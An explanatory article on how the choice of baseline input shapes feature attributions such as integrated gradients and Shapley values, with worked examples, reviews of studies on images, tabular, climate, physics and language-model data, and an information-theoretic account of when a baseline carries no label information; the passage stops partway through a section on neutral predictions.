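# Choosing the baseline input in feature attribution, and what the baseline says about the label

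## What is a baseline, and why do attribution methods need one?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence, or an entry in a loan application, contributed to the output. Many of these methods compare the model's output for that input with its output for a second input, the baseline, and divide the difference among the features. For images, the baseline is often a black picture; for a table of customers, it may be the average record. Researchers usually want the baseline to represent the absence of information, but they disagree about which inputs do that, or whether any input can.

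The models in question are mostly classifiers, which map an input x to a probability q(Y|x) for each possible value of the label Y. A neural network classifier first computes an unbounded number for each class, called the logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which equals the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the class of interest. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 2 to a probability of about 0.88.

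An attribution method explains a single number, f(x), and users normally choose either a class's probability or its logit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a reason to prefer the logit. Suppose the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and both features are 0 at the baseline, where the probability is 0.5. At the input (50, 0), the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets all the credit for the increase of about 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still almost exactly 1, but the two features share the credit equally, so x₁ gets only about 0.25 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

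Everyday explanations are comparisons too. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on philosophy and cognitive science, reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, so every explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even if Q is unstated. For example, asking why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed is different from asking why she opened the door rather than the window. With a classifier, the comparison can be between labels (why "dog" rather than "cat"?), in which case f should be the difference between two logits. It can also be between inputs (why is the probability 0.88 for this input when it is 0.27 for that one?), in which case the baseline is the input with probability 0.27. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, made this connection explicit for one large group of methods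 and concluded that users should choose reference inputs to fit their question.

### Dividing up the difference

The obvious way to score a feature is by the gradient, the rate at which f changes when that feature changes a little. This needs no baseline, and it fails on very simple functions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for an output that nothing else could have produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), is to start from a baseline x' and add up the gradients along the straight line to x:

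IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along the path, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from baseline to input. In the flat example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1, the whole change in f.

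IG attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. To prove it, let g(α) = f(x' + α(x − x')) be the output at a point on the line from x' to x. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x'), on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. The proof requires f to be differentiable almost everywhere, which holds for networks with the usual components. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, so completeness is also a useful check on their output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring the total within 5% of the difference in outputs, and advised adding more whenever the two don't match.

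The baseline Shapley value reaches the same total by another route. It adapts a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, for sharing a joint gain or cost among the participants. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out the version with a single baseline. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the output when the features in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With n features in total, which together form the set N, feature i receives

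φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in output when feature i switches from its baseline value to its actual value, with the features in S already at their actual values. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which the features before i are exactly those in S. So φᵢ is the average effect of switching feature i to its actual value, over all orders of switching the features.

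Completeness follows because the changes add up to the same total in every order. Each step starts from the output at which the previous step ended, so the intermediate outputs cancel and the sum is v(N) − v(∅), which is f(x) − f(x'). The averaged changes therefore also add up to this difference. Computing the average exactly is impractical with many features, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets and even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. Programs sample some of the orders instead.

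The attributions from the two formulas add up to the same total, but the formulas can divide it differently. Sundararajan and Najmi worked through f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to the input values. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. x₁ adds 125 if it goes first and 215 if it goes second, so it gets 170 and x₂ gets the remaining 46. When f is linear, the methods agree, and each feature gets its coefficient times xᵢ − x'ᵢ.

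Other methods also need a reference. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. This method, called occlusion, uses grey as the reference for the pixels the square covers. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer, so that the contributions sum to the difference in output.

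Some methods have a baseline that nobody chose. In a linear model, scoring a feature by its coefficient times its value measures the effect of moving the feature from 0 to that value, so the baseline is 0. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, showed how arbitrary this baseline can be. They wrote a model that included gender in two equivalent ways, coding male as 0 in the first and as 1 in the second. For the same man and the same prediction, gender received an attribution of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, claim that every additive method requires a reference, stated or not. Plain gradients need no baseline because they do not divide a difference in output among the features. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a weakness, because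 a gradient describes how the output behaves at one point but not how the output reached its value there.

### A worked example

A toy spam filter computes the log-odds of spam as f(x) = 2·x₁ + x₂ − 1, where x₁ is 1 if an email contains a suspicious link and x₂ is 1 if the sender is unknown. The email to explain has both, so x = (1, 1), f(x) = 2, and the probability of spam is 0.88.

The baseline (0, 0) represents an email that has no link and comes from a known sender. There, f(x') = −1 and the probability is 0.27, so the difference to divide between the two features is f(x) − f(x') = 3. Because the function is linear, IG and the baseline Shapley value both give 2 to the link and 1 to the sender.

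If the baseline is instead (1, 0), an email that has the link but comes from a known sender, then f(x') = 1 and the probability is 0.73. The difference f(x) − f(x') is only 1, so the link gets 0 and the sender gets 1.

Both calculations use the same filter and the same email, and both answers are correct. The attributions (2, 1) explain why this email scores higher than a harmless one, while (0, 1) explain why it scores higher than an email with the same link from someone the recipient knows. A user who saw only the second pair, without its baseline, might well conclude that the filter ignores links.

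Sundararajan and Najmi make use of this freedom. A rejected loan applicant gains little from learning that her age counted against her. If the baseline has the same age as she does, age gets an attribution of 0, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to things she could change. They acknowledge that this requires somebody to select the baseline and readers to keep it in mind.

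### The 2017 argument for a neutral baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a more general baseline than one chosen to suit each question. They reasoned that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause, so an attribution needs a way to represent the cause's absence. They represented it with a single baseline input, and claimed that most deep networks have a natural one, at which the prediction is neutral. For object recognition they used the black image.

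A neutral baseline makes attributions easier to interpret because of completeness, the property that attributions sum to f(x) − f(x'). If the baseline score f(x') is close to 0, the attributions sum to roughly f(x), so a reader can treat them as dividing up the output and ignore the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" therefore recommends that developers check for a near-zero score at the baseline. But its f is a score between 0 and 1, and a model can give one class a near-zero probability without being undecided. With a thousand labels the distinction may not matter much, since an undecided model gives each label about 0.001. With two labels it matters a great deal, because a near-zero probability of spam means the model is nearly certain that the email is legitimate.

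A near-zero score is also easy to get from a bad baseline, and they knew this. Someone can take a picture of a microscope and alter it imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions against that picture would then reflect its own peculiarities. For this reason they also wanted the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal". The spam filter has the same problem without any tampering. On the log-odds scale an undecided baseline is one with f(x') = 0, and both (0, 1) and (½, 0) qualify. Against (0, 1) the attributions are (2, 0), and against (½, 0) they are (1, 1). Both pairs sum to f(x) = 2, as promised, and they disagree about whether the sender mattered at all. (No email contains half a link, either.)

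"Absence of signal" is a looser condition than one on the network's score. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" treats both a black image and random noise as meeting it, but prefers black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, the paper uses a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network. This vector doesn't correspond to any valid input. The paper's reason for using it is that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors.

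Cui and Fan (2026) reject the near-zero rule in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They study object detection, where a network outputs a class score and the coordinates of a box for each object. The detector they studied still produces boxes and scores for a black image, and they consider it almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input that yields it. They would choose the baseline based on the input alone, accept whatever output it produces, and claim to explain only the difference between that output and the output for the actual image.

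They are right about the algebra, since completeness holds whatever the value of f(x'). Their approach means that readers can no longer ignore the baseline, which seems reasonable where no neutral output exists. But their default is still the black image, because they hold that both people and models read pixel values from zero upwards. This reasoning is close to the 2017 intuition about absence and has no more evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral, uninformative baseline must exist. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because "it states the question being asked".

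The word "uninformative" is also used somewhat loosely. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, describes DeepLIFT's reference as a "typical uninformative background value". A typical value could easily differ from an uninformative one, and telling them apart requires a measure of information about the label.

### Label distributions and information

Information theory has standard measures for this, which we can illustrate with a bag of two coins. One coin is fair and the other has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. The coin is the input X, and the result of the toss is the label Y.

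The marginal label distribution is the frequency of each label before anyone looks at the input:

p(Y) = Σₓ p(x) p(Y|x)

For heads this is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. The conditional label distribution is the frequency once the input is known:

p(Y|x) = p(x, Y) / p(x)

It assigns heads a probability of ½ for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one. A classifier's q(Y|x) estimates this distribution.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the label, in bits when the logarithm has base 2:

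H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A toss of the fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of the two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. A toss of a coin drawn at random from the bag, which lands heads with probability ¾, has an entropy of 0.811 bits.

The KL divergence measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution r, and is zero only when they are equal:

D(p‖r) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / r(y)]

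With the marginal distribution as r, the two-headed coin comes out at 0.415 bits and the fair coin at 0.208.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the input:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once we know the coin, here ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The average of the two KL divergences, 0.415 and 0.208, is also 0.311, because mutual information always equals the average divergence of p(Y|x) from p(Y).

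Learning that a coin is fair can be informative, even though it means heads and tails are equally likely. Anyone who expected heads three times in four learns something, although the next toss becomes harder to predict. The fair coin's divergence from that marginal distribution is therefore not zero.

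## Which baselines are in use, and how much do they change the attributions?

People choose most baselines by intuition about what a missing feature looks like, and few by calculating what the baseline reveals about the label. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes the usual choices for images and the assumption behind each. Most of these choices can also be used for tabular data, and some for text.

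### Constant baselines

Many users set every feature to zero, which makes an image black. They assume that zero means absence, which is plausible for pixel brightness but false for many other features. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn et al., 2021) gives the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for four categories, so 0 is one of the categories. In particle physics, an angle can run from −π to π, and *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj et al., 2024) notes that an angle of 0 has a specific meaning.

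Using the mean assumes that a typical value is a neutral one. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, consider the mean especially informative for scientists, because the attributions then show which departures from the average mattered. But the mean can be an odd input. Sarpong and Commey point out that the mean of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image. For a yes-or-no feature, the mean is usually a fraction that no record contains. The median mostly avoids this, and outliers affect it less, but a record of medians can still combine values that never occur together.

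With any constant baseline, IG has the problem that a feature equal to its baseline value gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. This happens because IG multiplies the feature's average slope by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. The baseline Shapley value also gives such a feature zero, because switching a feature to the value it already has doesn't change the model's output.

Sturmfels and colleagues examined a model's prediction of "killer whale" for a photograph of one. With a black baseline, the black parts of the whale got no credit for the prediction. A baseline of another colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. In their medical example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. If the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0.

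For example, suppose a model's risk score is the distance between the patient's blood sugar and a healthy level of 5. The patient's blood sugar is 0, so the score is 5. A baseline of 5 gives blood sugar an attribution of 5, and a baseline of 0 gives it an attribution of 0. A baseline of 10 also gives it 0, because the risk score there is also 5. Along the path from 10 to 0, the score falls by 5 and then rises by 5, so the changes cancel.

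Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that the zero scores can be defended on the grounds that missing features should get no credit. Zero scores can even be useful, as with the loan applicant whose age the baseline holds fixed. But the defence works only if the baseline value means that the feature is missing, which is not true of a black baseline when the photograph shows a whale's black skin.

### Distance, blur and noise

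The maximum distance baseline avoids the problem by moving each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is further away. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of 200 goes to 0 and a pixel of 100 goes to 255. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so none gets zero attribution for matching it. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues concede that it contains a lot of information about the original and doesn't really represent missing features.

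A blurred copy of the image is a more intuitive way to represent missing information. Blurring removes edges and texture but keeps broad patches of colour, so using it as the baseline means assuming that the information lies in the detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so they tend to get little credit, and the attributions favour edges. The remaining colours could also be evidence. A blurred goldfinch on a green background is still a yellow patch on green, and a network may well recognise it.

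Uniform noise draws each pixel at random from the whole valid range. This treats every brightness as equally likely and every pixel as independent of its neighbours, neither of which is true of photographs. Gaussian noise starts from the image itself and adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to each pixel, keeping values within the valid range. The baseline retains most of the image when σ is small and approaches uniform noise when σ is very large. With either kind of noise, some pixels will land close to their actual values by chance and receive little attribution, which leaves speckles in the attribution map.

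### Expected gradients

The usual remedy for the speckles is to average the attributions over many baselines. Once users do this, the reference distribution takes over the role of the baseline. Expected gradients, a method that Sturmfels and colleagues take from earlier work by Erion and colleagues, combines this average with the average along the path:

EGᵢ = E [ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ ]

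E is the average over random draws of a baseline x' from the reference distribution D and a number α between 0 and 1. In practice, a program draws one training example and one value of α, moves a fraction α of the way from the example to the input, computes the gradient there and multiplies it by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. It repeats this k times and averages the results.

D is usually the training data. The argument for this choice is that supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so that distribution is the natural substitute for an unknown pixel value. The user then doesn't have to invent a model of missing pixels. The points along the path are still unnatural, however, because the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

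Averaging over baselines preserves completeness. For each baseline the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x'), so their average sums to f(x) minus the average of f(x') over D. In the blood sugar example, suppose the reference patients have levels of 4, 5, 6 and 9. Their risk scores are 1, 0, 1 and 4, with an average of 1.5. The patient at 0 is now compared with this average and gets an attribution of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum approaches its target more slowly than with a single baseline, and left users to decide whether the slower convergence is acceptable.

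Averaging over baselines can still leave a feature with an ordinary value with little or no attribution. If f is linear with coefficient wᵢ for feature i, the average attribution is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean of x'ᵢ. IG gives the same result with the mean record as its baseline, so a feature at its mean still gets zero. In the extreme case of Gaussian noise centred on the input, the mean of the baselines is the input itself (apart from any clipping at the ends of the range), so every feature in a linear model gets an average attribution of zero. Any nonzero attributions in such a map come from nonlinearity in the function.

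### Tests on images and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues also compared the baselines on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet's validation set. For each baseline, they ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified test images by attribution. They then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either mean or blurred values and recorded how far the logit for the correct class fell, with a steep fall counting in favour of the baseline.

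Training samples and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble the way it removes pixels. A second test replaced a box around the centre of mass of the attributions. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the object in a photograph is usually near the middle.

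These results are preliminary. Sturmfels and colleagues tried one blur width (σ = 20) and one level of Gaussian noise (σ = 1), choices they called somewhat arbitrary. They used 500 samples for every method, although averaging over a distribution requires more, and they declined to name a best baseline. Sarpong and Commey credit them with a stronger finding, that most features' attributions have opposite signs under zero and mean baselines. The 2020 article by Sturmfels and colleagues reports no such comparison, and its maps show absolute values, which omit the sign.

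Haug and colleagues ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, ranging from 1,993 communities with 100 features each to 50,000 card transactions with 30. The others covered spam, criminal reoffending and movements recorded by a waist sensor. The researchers used KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to explain a network with one hidden layer. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP both approximate Shapley values. They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

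No baseline was best in every case. Averaged over the tables, the constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines performed similarly, while uniform noise and maximum distance often did little or no better than a random baseline. On the card transactions, where 99.8% of the records belong to one class, all the baselines performed equally well.

Uniform noise did poorly on tabular data, which contradicts its good result on images. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws fall outside the distribution of tabular data, and that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to that distribution. This doesn't explain the result on images, because uniform noise is at least as far from the distribution of photographs. They explain the Gaussian noise result by saying that many natural quantities follow a normal distribution. This also seems doubtful, because they centred the noise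 on the record to be explained and not on the average of the data.

Preprocessing may account for some of the similarity among the successful baselines. Haug and colleagues rescaled each continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so a constant baseline of zero, the example they give, would also be the average record and almost the same as the expectation over training records. They explain the near-identical results for blurring similarly, since a strong blur approaches a constant. The test may therefore have compared fewer distinct baselines than it appears to.

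### Asking about a different year

The two tests above measured which baseline gives the best ranking. Mamalakis and colleagues instead held the prediction fixed and examined how the attributions change with the baseline. Their network receives a map of one year's average temperatures at 10,512 grid points and estimates the global mean temperature that greenhouse gases, volcanoes and other external influences would produce without the climate's own random variation. They trained it on maps from 70 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100, and its average error on maps from ten more simulations was about 0.07°C.

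For a simulated 2022 map, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They explained it against four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every point | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Mid-latitudes, including the Himalayas and eastern Asia |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
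| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With a zero baseline, the attributions show the network has learned that the tropics keep the planet well above freezing. This is true, but it isn't what most climate scientists want to know about 2022. The Himalayas are a strong factor when the baseline is 1850–1880, but not when it is zero.

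IG and DeepSHAP gave nearly identical maps when given the same baseline, possibly because the network was small and close to linear. A researcher who ran the two methods with different baselines would have seen a large disagreement and might have wrongly concluded that the methods caused it.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) supports this conclusion on a system where the right answers are known. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow, and compared its sensitivities and attributions with those computed directly from the equations. They concluded that methods with a built-in reference and methods with a chosen one measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation. The network's attributions could also differ most from the physics-based ones where its forecasts were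 best, so an accurate model and a stated baseline don't guarantee that the attributions describe the world.

Mamalakis and colleagues make an exception for classification. They argue that the classes already define the comparison, so a single baseline that gives every class the same probability should be enough. The spam filter is a counterexample. For some users, an email with the same link from a known sender is a sensible baseline, but the filter doesn't give it equal probabilities of being spam and not spam.

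### Background events as a baseline

In particle physics, the natural comparison is with ordinary collisions. Bardhan and colleagues simulated about a million collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Some produce a pair of vectorlike quarks, heavy particles that physicists have proposed but never observed. These events are the signal, and ten known processes supply the background. A two-layer network learned to tell signal from background.

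One particle physics study explained 5,000 signal events using three baseline methods. The first used a vector of zeros. The second used 200 background events, about 20 from each process, and averaged the resulting attributions. The third weighted that average toward the processes that occur more often. The summed sideways momentum of the particles had the highest attribution in all three. The masses of individual jets, which are sprays of particles, ranked in the top five under the zero baseline and the unweighted average, even though they barely distinguish signal from background. They ranked much lower under the weighted average.

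To compare the rankings, they trained new networks on only the k highest-ranked features. For k up to about 15, the features from the averaged baselines gave higher accuracy than those from the zero baseline, and the weighted average did slightly better than the unweighted one. A test that deleted features without retraining showed no clear pattern. They think this is mostly because so many of the features overlap.

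The result fits the suggestion by Haug and colleagues that baselines should resemble the data. But the retraining test measures how well features separate signal from background, which is the same comparison that a baseline averaged over background events makes. The result shows that zero is a poor baseline for selecting features in this task, but retraining can't settle whether attributions computed with a zero baseline also misdescribe what the original network did.

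### Language models

Text has no equivalent of a black pixel. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The baseline can be a vector of zeros, the average embedding, the padding token that fills up short texts, or the mask token that replaces hidden words when some models are trained to predict them.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared all four baselines. The model was BERTAgent, a version of the language model RoBERTa that scores how far a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and achieve goals. The score can be positive or negative, so a score near zero is a reasonable sign of a neutral text, which a near-zero probability of spam is not. The texts were 1,600 tweets about Covid-19, 1,500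 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression and 300 very short tweets. Each baseline kept the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of the text, and replaced everything else.

One study compared four baselines for IG, including zeros and the mask token, using 300 steps. It tested the attributions by removing the words with the largest ones, which should change the score a lot, and by keeping only those words, which should change it little. The four baselines gave similar results on both tests, though the mask token was consistently the worst by a statistically significant margin. The other three were about equal. Zeros also gave a baseline score closer to zero than the others did at nearly every text length, except roughly 10 to 20 tokens. The mask token had the smallest error in approximating the integral, with zeros close behind.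 The study chose zeros as its baseline.

This is the smallest baseline effect in any of these studies. However, the curves average over hundreds of texts, so they could look similar even if the scores of individual words changed a lot. They also come from a single model with a single kind of output.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the opposite recommendation for diffusion language models, which is to use the mask token as the baseline. These models learn to write by filling in masked tokens at any position, so the mask becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position". The paper argues that models that predict one token after another have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information.

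The two positions are compatible. RoBERTa also saw masks in training, but only for a small share of the tokens in each text, so a text made up entirely of masks was unfamiliar to it. The argument for diffusion models has a gap, however, because the model was trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token, while the paper describes the whole path as running through states seen in training. Between the ends, the embedding is a blend of the mask and a word, and doesn't match that of any token.

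Expected gradients uses real prompts as the baseline, so there is no need to choose a special token. *XU-RS* (2026), which studies what makes language models uncertain about their answers to test questions, used 256 training prompts as the reference distribution for SmolLM3. For a Llama model, it averaged over three collections of 1,024 prompts each. It then tested the top-ranked token by setting its embedding to zero and comparing the effect with that of 20 randomly drawn tokens. The study therefore defines absence in two ways, using training prompts for the attribution and zeros for the test.

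Other researchers report much less about their baselines. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares attributions with brain activity, describes its IG baseline only as the default in the software library Captum. For a related method that scores whole layers, the researchers replaced every token ID with 0. ID 0 is the first entry in the model's vocabulary, which in some vocabularies is an ordinary punctuation mark.

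### Internal activations

Researchers also apply IG inside networks, to measure how much one layer's activations contribute to the next layer's. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses two candidate baselines for this, zero and the mean activation over a dataset. Neither is fully consistent from one layer to the next.

Suppose a unit applies ReLU to an input that is −1 or 1 equally often. The mean input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the mean output is ½. If the mean is the baseline in every layer, this unit's output is measured from ½, while the attributions from the layer below add up to its difference from 0. Using zero as the baseline everywhere would fix this unit but not one that applies a sigmoid, whose output at 0 is ½. Apollo Research acknowledged that it had no principled way of choosing a baseline. One commenter on the post doubted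 that completeness is worth having. The reply was that scores without some such bound can hardly be called attributions.

*LIG* (2026) describes a case where a feature equals its baseline by design. In a transformer, each token's new vector depends on that token and on the others. One of the paper's baselines is the token's own current vector, so the token's contribution to itself is always zero and can't show how much the new vector depends on the current one. To fix this, *LIG* takes the token's self-contribution from a run with a zero baseline and rescales it by the ratio of the other tokens' total contributions in the two runs. This produces a usable number, but by completeness the other tokens already account for the whole difference from the baseline, so the added score is not a share of that difference.

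### Are attributions arbitrary?

A critic could take this as proof that attributions are arbitrary. If the same prediction can be explained with or without the Himalayas, a user can pick whichever explanation is more convenient, and a reader has no way to object.

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey reply that different baselines answer different questions, as the spam filter's two sets of attributions did. They consider baseline dependence a failure only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or present an attribution as definitive when it depends on a choice they made. They add that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and the other choices. The climate study supports this, since IG and DeepSHAP agreed as long as they used the same baseline.

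Their survey ends with a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attributions:

1. The model and the output to be explained
2. What counts as a feature, and how the scores were processed for display
3. The baseline, or the reference distribution and the number of samples
4. How absent features are filled in
5. The path or sampling scheme
6. Which mathematical properties the method satisfies
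7. The approximation error and random seeds
8. Whether the attributions change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised
9. A measure of accuracy and one of stability
10. The known failures that may apply

This is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, and no professional body has adopted it. In one of their worked examples, the third item is a single line specifying a blurred copy of the input with a blur width of 30 pixels.

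The reply answers the charge of arbitrariness, because once the baseline is fixed and stated, the attribution is as determinate as any other calculation, and a reader can object to the comparison itself. But stating the baseline doesn't make every comparison worth making. Few people want to know why a photograph scores higher than television static. Sarpong and Commey seem to accept this elsewhere in the survey. They call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images, which it couldn't be if baselines only answered different questions, and they recommend a blurred or mean image, citing the 2020 comparison that did not pick a winner.

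Some researchers also claim that their baseline contains no information, which can be false even when they state exactly what the baseline is. Bardhan and colleagues, for example, describe theirs in full, including the number of events from each process. They also write that the background class contains no information about the signal class, but anyone who learns that an event is background knows its label.

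## When does a baseline carry no information about the label?

Suppose someone knows only how common each label is, and then learns that the input is x'. If the baseline carries no information about the label, this person's expectations should stay as they were:

p(Y|x') = p(Y)

Whether an input passes this test depends on the label frequencies as well as on the input. Bardhan and colleagues, for example, used background collisions. In a dataset where half the events are signal, learning that an event is background settles which of two equally likely labels it has. At a real collider, almost every event is background, so learning that a particular event is background adds little information.

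The KL divergence D(p(Y|x')‖p(Y)) measures how far an input is from meeting the criterion.

For example, suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default, so p(Y) = (0.9, 0.1), with repayment listed first. A baseline borrower who is as likely to default as to repay has p(Y|x') = (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.424 + 1.161 = 0.737 bits.

Averaging this quantity over all inputs gives the mutual information, as with the two coins. Weighting each input's divergence by p(x) and adding the results gives the sum over inputs and labels of p(x, y) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]. The logarithm splits into log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y). The log₂ p(y|x) terms add up to −H(Y|X). In the −log₂ p(y) terms, summing p(x, y) over the inputs leaves p(y), so they add up to H(Y). The total is H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is I(X;Y).

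I(X;Y) can't exceed H(Y), which is 0.469 bits here, so borrowers are on average at most 0.469 bits from the label frequencies, whatever features the lender records. The 50:50 borrower, at 0.737 bits, is therefore more informative than the average borrower can be.

### Negative information

The entropy change, H(Y) − H(Y|x'), is another way to score a single input. It also averages to I(X;Y), but it can be negative. For the 50:50 borrower it is 0.469 − 1 = −0.531 bits, because knowing the input makes the outcome harder to predict.

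This measure comes from research on how much a single stimulus reveals about a nerve cell's response, or the reverse. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, objected that under the usual definition, the information from successive observations isn't additive. They proposed an alternative and proved that no other measure is additive. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) gives their measure as the change in entropy, and notes that accepting negative values makes it additive.

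Suppose the first thing the lender learns about an applicant raises her probability of default from 0.1 to 0.5, and the second brings it back to 0.1. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits and then falls by 0.531 bits, so the changes cancel, as they should when the probability returns to its starting value. The KL divergences of the two steps are 0.737 and 0.531 bits, which add up to 1.268 bits even though the final distribution is the same as the original.

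*Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) describes the drawback of the entropy change. A rat runs along a track, and one of its nerve cells is silent except at a single spot, where it fires at a varying rate. Learning that the rat is at that spot can make the firing rate harder to predict. The entropy change then ranks the spot as the least informative place on the track, although it is the only place the cell responds to. The KL divergence ranks it as the most informative. The KL divergence is also the only one of these measures that averages to I(X;Y) and is never negative. Any weighted mix of the two also averages to I(X;Y), so that average is no reason to prefer one over the other, and Bezzi concludes that the choice depends on the question.

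A baseline carries information about the label if it changes what we expect the label to be, and the entropy change can miss this completely. Suppose the prior p(Y) is (0.9, 0.1) and the baseline is a borrower who will probably default, with p(Y|x') = (0.1, 0.9). The two distributions have the same entropy, so the entropy change is zero, but the KL divergence between them is 2.54 bits.

### Three neutral predictions

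Researchers who ask for a neutral prediction can mean the label frequencies, equal probabilities for all classes, or the threshold at which someone acts on the prediction. The choice affects the attributions because they sum to f(x) − f(x'). In the lending example, the log-odds of default are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 at the label frequencies and 0 at equal probabilities. For an applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.5, the attributions therefore sum to +2.20 if the baseline predicts the label frequencies and to 0 if it predicts equal probabilities.

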